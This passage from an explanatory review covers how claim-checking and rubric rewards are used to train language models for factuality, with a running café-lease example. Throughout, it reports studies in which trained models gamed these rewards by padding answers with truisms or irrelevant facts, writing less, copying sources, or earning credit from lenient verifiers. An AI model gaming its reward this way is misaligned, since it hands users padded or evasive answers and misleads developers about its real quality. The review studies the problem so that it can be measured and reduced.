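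The choice of source matters too, though the evidence on how much is mixed. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia and found little effect. The counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for methods that write long responses, and the ranking of the methods changed. The drop in precision is compatible with *FactAlign*'s result, since two measurements can be highly correlated while one is consistently lower, but the change in ranking is harder to explain this way.

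Sources can also be wrong or contradict each other. Wikipedia pages gave different dates for when the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See. Web searches are worse, and Rajendhran and colleagues found that they sometimes returned passages both supporting and contradicting a claim, which flipped the verdict. In the café answer, the evidence for the rent and perhaps the kitchen is a listing by an agent who wants to let the unit, so marking those claims as supported shows only that the agent makes them too.

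Finally, a verifier may rely on its own assumptions rather than the source text. Several of the verifiers that Min and colleagues tested accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although the Wikipedia passage describes him as Canadian.

### A checker that called almost everything neutral

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, found that a checker that seems reasonable can fail badly. They compared four checkers for medical answers, each of which labelled a claim as supported, contradicted or neutral given the retrieved evidence. One used a medical language model with 8 billion parameters and chose labels by comparing the probabilities the model gave them. It labelled 97 to 99 percent of claims neutral.

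The researchers had planned to use these labels in a training reward. The reward multiplied a base score, mostly for matching a reference answer, by 1 + φ, where φ averages the verdicts on the claims. A supported claim counts for up to +1, a contradicted one for down to −1.5 and a neutral one for 0. Because the checker labeled nearly every claim neutral, φ stayed close to 0 and the multiplier close to 1. The model could still learn from differences in the base score between answers, but the checker contributed almost nothing.

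The researchers traced the failure to three causes by fixing them in turn.

- The software cut the evidence off after 256 tokens, often leaving only a sentence or two. Extending it to 768 raised the share of supported claims from 0 to 35.7 percent.
- It had split answers by sentence, so that many claims contained several propositions. Better splitting raised the share slightly, to 37.5 percent.
- The scoring by probabilities favoured "neutral". Having GPT-4o-mini judge the claims instead raised the share to between 65.6 and 77.5 percent.

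Without any of these fixes, a much smaller classifier trained on medical examples of whether one statement follows from another found 54 percent of claims supported. A GPT-based checker found support for 80.1 percent of the claims in answers from the model trained with the faulty checker, while the faulty checker itself had found support for 0 percent. These figures come from one training run per setup, but the gap is too wide for chance to be a likely explanation.

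The model behind the faulty checker does well on standard tests with a balanced mix of labels, so its test accuracy didn't reveal the problem. Counting the labels on a sample of the answers it was meant to grade would have revealed it in minutes.

### Misleading order and padding

Even with perfect verdicts, the score ignores how the claims fit together and whether they were worth making.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* tests the first weakness with MontageLie, a benchmark of 1,303 cases. Each case starts from an accurate summary of a book or a television episode. A language model lists the events, software shuffles them, and the model writes them up as if they had happened in the new order. In one example, Mike's violence came before Amy broke up with him and went out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the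 violence.

The test is whether a checker scores the accurate summary higher than the misleading one. A perfect checker would get 100, and random guessing would get 50. FActScore got 50.45, as expected, because every event in the misleading version really happened. GPT-4o-mini got 64.23 when it read each text whole. The researchers' own method, DoveScore, also checks whether the events are in the right order, and it got 65.25. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and a current model reading the whole text would probably do better.

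Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested the second weakness. They taught a small model, by example, to write biographies full of repeated claims or trivial ones, such as that the subject is a person. Its FActScore was 54.0 percent for normal biographies, 83.0 percent for trivial ones and 78.0 percent for repetitive ones. SAFE scores were inflated to a similar degree. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82.2 percent with trivial claims. The researchers also put errors into about half of the supported claims in normal biographies. Appending enough uninformative sentences could still lift the score above that of the originals.

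Adding ten claims such as "Mill Street is a street" and "A lease is a contract" to the café answer would likewise raise its precision from 83 to 94 percent, without correcting its error about the lease.

The proposed remedy, Core, filters the claims before the verifier checks them. It gives each claim a weight of −log p, where p is the estimated probability of the claim given only obvious facts about the subject, such as that the person exists. A claim that anyone could guess has a weight near zero. Core then removes repetition by considering only sets of claims in which no claim implies another and picking the set with the greatest total weight. With this filter, the normal biographies scored 49.6 percent, the trivial ones 36.2 and the repetitive ones 21.9.

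Core measures how surprising a claim is, not how useful it is, so relevance needs a separate check. The exact year someone built the unit on Mill Street would be surprising and true, but of little use to the owner. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, another set of prompts, for methods that write long responses.

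### How much ground truth gets into the score

Claim checking does bring in information from outside the model, but only what the source contains, the search finds and the verifier reads correctly. Suppose a share p of an answer's claims is true. Let c be the chance that the checker finds and recognises evidence for a true claim, and f the chance that it accepts a false one. The expected score is then

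p · c + (1 − p) · f.

A low score can therefore mean that the answer is wrong or that its subject is poorly documented. Min and colleagues tried to find out which explained ChatGPT's especially low scores on biographies of little-known people. They searched the rest of the web for 30 claims that Wikipedia didn't support and could confirm only three, so most of the low score on these biographies was probably due to errors.

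In the café example, however, her accounts and the draft lease are not online, so a checker with only a search engine would find support for at most four of the six facts. It would mark the claim about her profit as unsupported even though it is true, and would do the same to the claim about the lease whether or not it was true. The score would therefore not show whether the answer was right about the two facts that matter most to her decision.

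She could fix this by uploading both documents. A developer training a model often can't, because many practice questions don't come from real people. Chen and colleagues, for example, had a language model write all 7,000 of theirs.

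## Training a model on claim checks

A developer who can score an answer's claims can also use the score as a reward to train a model. Errors in the checker then do more harm than when the score is only used to measure the model, because training will produce more of any kind of answer that the checker wrongly favours.

### Learning from ranked pairs

The first experiments scored all the answers before training began, because checking was too slow to do during training. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each prompt and scored them with FActScore. In every pair of answers to the same prompt, they marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as better. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the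 worse one and needs no separate reward model.

This worked well on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Correct facts in its biographies rose from an average of 12.2 to 17.1, and incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. A second version of the method used no outside source. Software turned each claim into a question, a language model answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer became the claim's score. Training on these scores cut incorrect facts to 2.1, but it also cut correct facts to 11.3. With the older Llama 1, correct facts fell from 13.8 to 10.6. So on biographies, training without outside evidence reduced errors partly by making the model say less.

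Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to train the first version and to grade it, so they also paid people to check some Llama 1 answers. For biographies, accuracy as judged by people rose by 26 points and FActScore rose by 25. For medical questions, they rose by 18 and 27 points. Accuracy improved in both cases, but up to a third of the FActScore gain on medical questions may not reflect more accurate answers.

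In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how this kind of training affects helpfulness. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. Training it to follow instructions produced biographies with 24.6 correct facts and 35.0 errors on average, while training it only on factuality produced 19.8 correct facts and 23.9 errors. On general prompts, a judge model preferred the factuality-trained model's answers only 40.8 percent of the time.

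To fix this, they used both kinds of pairs, but applied the factuality pairs only to prompts that call for facts, which excludes requests such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Together with a change to the earlier fine-tuning stage, this raised FActScore by 5.6 points over the standard recipe. The resulting model gave 25.9 correct facts per biography and had a win rate of 51.2 percent.

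Lin and colleagues also found that training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. Giving a smaller model access to retrieved documents raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. But when they trained the model to prefer those answers to its own unaided ones, its unaided score fell to 23.5. Their explanation is that the better answers contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to state things it didn't know. This is why later methods mostly train a model on answers it wrote without help.

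### A reward with three parts

Ranked pairs go out of date because the model changes during training, while the pairs still show its old mistakes. In *online* reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout, so the checker has to work quickly enough to keep up. Chen and colleagues at Meta did this with their faster version of VeriScore, but still devoted 32 of the 72 GPUs in their training run to checking claims.

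They expected a model to game a reward for precision alone by saying less. Rewarding detail as well would leave another loophole. A model that recited the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score well on both. They therefore gave each answer the reward

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

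The first term is precision. The extra 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero and also means that one correct claim out of one scores 1/2, while ten out of ten score 10/11. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 5 supported claims to 10 adds 0.61λ, while going from 40 to 45 adds 0.12λ. For the third term, the untrained model writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether the new answer is better.

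The value of λ determines how many errors a longer answer may contain and still win. Compare a short answer with five claims, all supported, and a long one with fifty claims, of which forty are supported. Leaving out the judge's vote, they earn:

| λ | 5 of 5 supported | 40 of 50 supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.784 |
| 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.821 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.16 |

Training favours the answer with ten unsupported claims over the one with none only when λ is above about 0.026. Someone who wants background reading might agree with that choice, but a café owner about to sign a lease probably wouldn't. The evidence can't settle the value of λ, because λ expresses how much added detail makes up for an error.

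### What each part of the reward did

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate its own most accurate answers, then applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of fact-seeking prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the original model's, so 50 percent means no change.

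| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
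| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims. The answers didn't become less detailed, which the researchers had feared, but GPT-4o rated them lower, apparently because some of the facts had little to do with the question.

Adding the detail term improved both factual measures again, and the resulting model would rank best in the table on precision and detail alone. But its win rate fell further, to 36.9 percent. The researchers found that the model had inflated both measures with general statements that were true but less relevant.

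In an early run, for example, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It offered to say more about immigration law, then gave a long series of correct facts about it. The answer scored high on precision and detail even though it contained almost nothing about Leon Wildes.

Combining precision with the judge's vote lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with using precision alone, but raised the win rate to 54.4 percent. Adding a small weight on detail produced about four more supported claims and two more unsupported ones. With ten times that weight, the answers contained 88 percent more supported claims than the untrained model's, but the win rate fell below 50 percent again, so the judge's vote had not stopped the gaming.

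Chen and colleagues chose precision with relevance as their main model. Its results differed greatly between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9 to 47.1 percent, so more than half of the claims still lacked support. On Factory, a set of especially hard prompts, precision rose from 22.2 to 54.8 percent, but the win rate was 47.1 percent.

They also trained a version with DPO, which reached nearly the same precision (67.8 percent) but a win rate of only 37.8 percent. They credit the difference to the fuller reward and to online training. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two, because they built the DPO pairs without considering relevance.

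### How easily padding still pays

The judge's vote is worth 0.1, about as much as ten percentage points of precision. Suppose again that a checker with every source supports five of the café answer's six facts. At λ = 0.01, the answer scores 5/7 + 0.01 · log 6, or 0.73, and 0.83 if the judge prefers it. Adding ten truisms such as "A lease is a contract" raises the score without the vote to 15/17 + 0.01 · log 16, or 0.91, so the padded answer scores higher even if it loses the vote. Correcting the claim about the lease would raise the score to 0.98 with the vote, but the model needs the terms of the lease to do that.

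The vote did help in Meta's experiment, probably because it decides between answers with similar precision. But when Amatya and colleagues trained a model on a reward of this kind, the average reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. This happened even when the reward included a relevance term, because the factuality term outweighed it. Such claims were about equally common across all the methods they tested that produce long answers.

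They also found that the reward in one method, KnowRL, mostly failed to measure factuality. It added up a format score, a verdict and a factuality score, but on open-ended prompts only the verdict still provided any signal. The model never produced the tags that the format score required, and the factuality score looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which a question doesn't have.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no people validated their results. They attribute this to cost, citing an estimate of $4 per response. At that price, checking one answer to each of the 183 biography prompts would have cost about $730, so a partial check seems affordable. They did use different judges, Llama in training and GPT-4o in the final evaluation, and they measured the final precision with the original VeriScore. This makes it less likely that the model exploited the quirks of one checker, but it doesn't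 address weaknesses that every version of VeriScore shares, such as giving full credit to filler.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Another way to stop padding is to give no partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward called Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"). A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved web documents, and the answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Adding truisms can't raise the score, because 1 is the maximum and a single contradiction still makes the score 0.

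This reward also processed two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time. It is faster because the software collects up to ten web pages for each prompt before training starts, and the verifier checks each answer in one pass without splitting it into claims.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with three different rewards.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score on AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) |
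| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| A judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also learned to decline some short questions. It answered "I don't know" to 55 percent of the questions in PopQA, a trivia benchmark, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22 to 40 percent.

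The model trained on VeriScore gamed its reward by including irrelevant facts and trivially true, high-level statements. This is some evidence that rewarding checkable claims might push a model toward safe, vague language, though it comes from examples rather than a count of how often this happened.

The helpfulness comparison may make Binary RAR look better than it is. The researchers say they stopped training whenever a score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10 percent. Yet the VeriScore model in the table lost 23 percent on AlpacaEval, so it is unclear how they applied the rule. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the VeriScore model lost only 8 percent.

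A model can easily exploit an all-or-nothing reward by writing less. If each claim has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has a 60 percent chance of being free of errors, and one with forty claims has a 13 percent chance. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model produced very short, uninformative answers when they set a low KL penalty, which is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward alone doesn't keep answers detailed, so the result depends on how well somebody sets the penalty.

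A second loophole is that a model can invent details no document mentions without being penalized, because the rule penalizes only contradicted claims. Song and colleagues found that evidence seldom contradicts the claims it fails to support, so most unsupported claims would go unpenalized. For example, an AI adviser could invent a footfall count for Mill Street, and no web page would contradict it. Qwen3-8B doesn't seem to have exploited this loophole much, because a separate test that required positive support also found fewer bad claims. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might exploit it more.

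### Paying for density

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to offset the incentive to give short answers. Their reward is 1 if the reference material supports every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for thin content, as rated by a language model, and up to 0.2 for garbled text.

This changes little. A bare answer that is certainly correct scores 0.8. A rich answer scores 1 if it has no errors and 0 if it has any, so it has the higher expected score only when its chance of having no errors is above 80 percent. A model that is right about each claim 98 percent of the time would do best to stop at about eleven claims.

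The trained models gave shorter, more accurate answers. On FActScore prompts, Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per answer to 8.0, and the share of correct claims rose from 29 to 76 percent. The share of responses without errors rose from 5 to 44 percent. But that 44 percent includes refusals, and the model refused about 30 percent of these prompts, so only about 14 percent of its responses were answers with every claim correct.

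They tried two other fixes. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original model's longer answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which produced longer answers and the lowest accuracy of all the versions.

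Two further results complicate the case for all-or-nothing rewards. When Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced their all-or-nothing reward with the share of claims that were supported, accuracy per claim was slightly better, so partial credit is not always worse. A model's caution can also depend on the prompt. They trained a model with an instruction to admit ignorance in half of its prompts, and when they tested it without the instruction on unanswerable questions, it refused none of them.

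### Rewards tied to what the model already knows

The methods described so far penalize a model for false claims but have no good measure of what it left out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLCF, a method that measures omissions by first finding out, for each question, what the model can say correctly before training begins.

1. The original model answers the question eight times.
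2. Software extracts the claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for the question.
4. The supported and refuted claims also serve to train a small model that estimates whether any new claim is true.

During training, an answer earns reward for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small model rates as true. Smaller reward terms cover format, length and general quality.

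The balance between these parts matters a great deal. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model. Recall and precision come from LongWiki, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, and the win rate against the original model comes from Factory.

| Share of the factual reward that depends on the truth estimate | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
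| None (checklist only) | 0.678 | 0.424 | 81.5% |
| Half | 0.681 | 0.552 | 65.5% |
| All | 0.369 | 0.724 | 15.3% |

With the checklist alone, the model covers slightly more and makes slightly more mistakes. With the truth estimate alone, it gives little information and the judge rates the result poorly. An even split between the two improves both recall and precision, though the win rate is still lower than with the checklist alone.

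Li, Wang and colleagues also trained models directly on FActScore. When they started from a version of the model already trained on another model's answers, this produced a higher FActScore than KLCF did (57.6 percent against 55.7) but a lower win rate on another benchmark, LongFact (29.6 percent against 79.3). That gap may partly reflect a judge's bias toward longer answers. Still, of all the models they trained from that version, the one trained on FActScore had the highest FActScore and the lowest win rates on both LongFact and Factory. When they started from the original model instead, KLCF had the higher FActScore too (61.2 percent against 54.8).

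KLCF needs no web searches during training. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. The preparation took 20 hours, but the time saved makes up for that after about 80 steps, and later runs can reuse the materials.

The method's drawback is that it takes in all its evidence before training. The small model that estimates truth is given no documents, and a policy can learn to produce false claims that this model rates as true. The checklist can include only what the original model said, so the policy gets no coverage credit for a relevant fact that the original model missed all eight times. The researchers acknowledge that the method may reinforce the original model's errors and cannot teach it new facts. They describe this as a trade-off between honesty and correctness.

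### Teaching a model to mark its doubts

*Calibration-aware generation* uses claim checks to create training examples instead of rewards. *Only Say What You Know* introduced it in 2026 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and software labels the step "reliable" or "unreliable" according to the share of its claims that are supported. GPT-5 then edits the final answer so that it depends only on the reliable steps. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the edited answer, so that it learns to label its own steps and leave the unreliable ones out of its answer.

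On a sample of 1,000 answers, the editing raised the share of supported claims from 68 to 80 percent. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 score (which combines precision with an estimate of completeness) from 65.6 to 69.1. A second stage, in which the model learned from a larger one, raised it to 70.6. Training a model simply to abstain when it was likely to be wrong lowered the score to 30.2.

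The labels seem to control the answers. When the researchers switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

There is less room for gaming here because no reward pushes the model towards a loophole. But the model inherits the checker's mistakes. VeriScore marks true claims about poorly documented subjects as unsupported, so the model may learn to doubt anything with little web coverage, which includes most of what matters to a small business.

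The answers also became 56 to 63 percent shorter, which cut response time by 21 to 37 percent. The researchers report no loss of helpfulness, but their score stops giving credit once an answer reaches the typical number of supported claims for its benchmark, so it can't detect the loss of useful detail beyond that point.

*Only Say What You Know* also tested two of the rival rewards. Qwen3-8B started with an F1 score of 65.6 and scored 65.2 after training on VeriScore and 65.8 after training on Binary RAR. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the score from 61.5 to about 68. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but the difference between the two models suggests that a gain on one model doesn't reliably carry over to another.

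### What the evidence can and cannot teach

These rewards bring in ground truth because a false claim about a date or a place lowers the model's reward when it conflicts with text from outside the model. Human checkers confirmed that errors had fallen in the answers from Tian and colleagues' model, but that was one small model in 2023, and most later results rely on automatic checkers alone.

The model mainly learns from this evidence which of its own claims tend to pass a check. That is useful, but much less so than seeing the evidence. In the experiments behind *Only Say What You Know*, Qwen3-8B scored 39.9 on biographies. Calibration training raised this to 49.7, while giving the untrained model retrieved documents raised it to 84.4. On FAVA, another set of prompts, the two made about the same small difference. Training on claim checks would not teach a model the rent on Mill Street. At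 best, the model would learn not to guess, so the owner would do better to paste in the listing.

Checking claims against documents creates another loophole, because the safest way to agree with a source is to repeat it. An adviser that copied the letting agent's listing word for word would have perfect factual precision. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats such copying as a form of reward hacking, and cites earlier research on AI search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful. To prevent this, the paper compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so that training never reinforces copied or empty sentences.

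Relevance has no comparable source of evidence. Meta's reward scores it using the preferences of an 8-billion-parameter model, and such preferences are a poor guide to facts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in one answer, their judge raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Using that judge's ratings as the reward increased the share of unsupported claims. A developer therefore needs both claim checks and a relevance score, and has to weight them without a way to measure which weights are right.

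Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, replace the general preference with a list of points that a useful answer to each question should cover. They also find that strict rewards for supported claims reduce coverage, while rewards for coverage alone weaken support. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a precision requirement to checklist rewards, under which each part of an answer must be both necessary and correct. With such a list, people can at least inspect and dispute what counts as relevant. For the café question, somebody would first have to decide whether the owner's evenings belong on the list.

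## Rewarding a checklist of criteria

Developers can use a list of points that a useful answer should cover as the whole reward, not just as an addition to claim checking. Such a list is called a *rubric*, a set of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which an answer either meets or doesn't. A criterion can be anything a grader could recognise, such as a fact to state, a warning to give or a mistake to avoid, so a rubric can cover parts of an answer that claim checking ignores.

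### From criteria to a reward

Experts can write rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria. But experts are slow and expensive, so most training rubrics come from language models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models wrote rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from a reference answer to each question. A typical rubric had seven or eight items, and the model labelled each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall" (a mistake to avoid).

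During training, a verifier reads each new answer and marks every criterion. Separate calls for each criterion get expensive, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes, so some systems ask for all the verdicts at once. Write w for a criterion's weight, and let c be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Then

reward = Σ w · c / Σ w,

where both sums run over all the criteria.

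One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential items (weight 1 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall (0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake), for a total of 5.3. An answer that gets the dose wrong, which is what the question asked for, but meets the other six criteria still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

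If the only criterion is "the final answer matches the known answer", the formula gives 1 or 0, which is the reward developers use for maths problems. A question with a checkable answer is therefore the one-criterion case. Longer rubrics change the marking. A simple rule can compare two numbers, but only a language model can decide whether an answer "explains that only a partial correction is safe at first".

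Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

### Why not ask for a single grade?

A judge can also grade each answer without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways. The best rubric version, in which the judge gave a single overall mark, beat grading without a rubric by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, which may inflate the HealthBench gain, but GPQA-Diamond is scored against an answer key.

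A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, helps to show where the gains come from.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

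A rubric written without any outside information helped about as much as a reference answer, so breaking the judgement into smaller questions seems useful in itself. Combining the two added another four points. Using the same fixed checklist for every prompt, with items such as "the response is concise", did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

Smaller questions also suit weaker judges. Models trained with judges of different sizes scored between 25.0 and 27.9 percent with rubrics and between 22.0 and 25.4 percent without them.

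The other advantage is that people can read a rubric. If an AI adviser's training rewarded it for recommending expansion, a café owner could find that criterion in the rubric and object to it, which she couldn't do if all she saw was a grade of 7 out of 10.

### A rubric that bad advice can pass

Here is a rubric for the café question. Each item is something a sensible person might look for.

| Criterion | Weight |
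| --- | --- |
| Compares the rent on the new unit with the café's present profit | 3 |
| Estimates the new shop's monthly sales | 3 |
| Names at least three risks | 2 |
| Gives a clear recommendation | 2 |

Suppose a model answers: "Yes, open this spring. Your £38,000 profit covers the £28,800 rent, and the lease lets you leave after twelve months. The new shop should sell about £11,000 a month by its sixth month. The main risks are bad weather, higher coffee prices and a slow first few weeks."

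This answer meets all four criteria and scores 1.0, but it is bad advice. It gets the length of the lease wrong (the lease runs for twenty-four months), its sales figure is a guess, the risks it lists are trivial, and it leaves out wages.

A more careful adviser might write: "Don't sign yet. The lease commits you to £57,600 in rent over two years, and you would also have to pay staff. Your profit is £38,000 a year. I can't estimate sales until you know how many people walk past, so count them for a fortnight." This advice meets only the first and last criteria and scores 0.5, so training would favour the worse answer.

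A better rubric would include wages and the true length of the lease. But its author would have to think of including wages, and would need the draft lease to know its length. Even with both added, the sales criterion would reward any estimate, however unrealistic.

### When the verifier gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the improvement from rubric training is real. The team, which included Gunjal, was at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B.

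They then compared the verifiers' marks with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which served as *held-out judges* (evaluators that play no part in training). On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of the judges on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 percent of each, but costs much more to run.

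Their main measure is the *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three outside judges rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N.

N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

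| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, nearly two thirds of the new credit was for things that none of the three judges found in the answer. A developer who knew only that the verifier was right 83 percent of the time would have had little reason to expect this. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise.

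Part of the rise could be noise. As real learning slows, more of the "new" credits will come from random variation in a verifier's verdicts, and those credits are more likely to be wrong. But noise can't explain the whole rise, because the weak verifier's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

The team collected 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had a language model sort them into three types of error. The café examples are invented.

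- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0 percent). The criterion requires the answer to cover both rent and wages, and the verifier passes an answer that covers only rent.
- *Treating something implicit as explicit* (34.6 percent). The criterion requires a warning that the lease runs for two years, and the verifier passes "read the lease carefully".
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4 percent). The criterion requires the notice period, and the verifier passes an answer that talks about the deposit.

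The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the problem more directly by having GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as correct in training. It deleted whatever the criterion required and left the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0 percent of the credits it had given the intact answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8 percent. Some edits may have left a trace of the required content, but it is unlikely that most did.

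Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the wrongly earned credit had made the medical models worse, using 1,000 HealthBench conversations with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports 25 percent, but its figures give 19.) The model still finished well above where it started, so it learned something even from a verifier this easy to fool. However, HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and the next result suggests that the benchmark misses much of the harm.

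### When the verifier is right and the answer is still worse

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they were not.

The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

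| | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. The researchers had a language model classify nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 percent depended on avoiding something, such as an error or a made-up claim. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6 percent of the inclusion criteria, by weight, to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was in safety disclaimers, such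 as advice to see a doctor, which are among the easiest criteria to meet.

It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can go wrong, so a rubric's author ends up with a list of things to include. A model that says more will tend to meet more of these criteria.

A claim checker would also miss this sort of padding. As answers to the same prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so factual precision would have stayed about the same.

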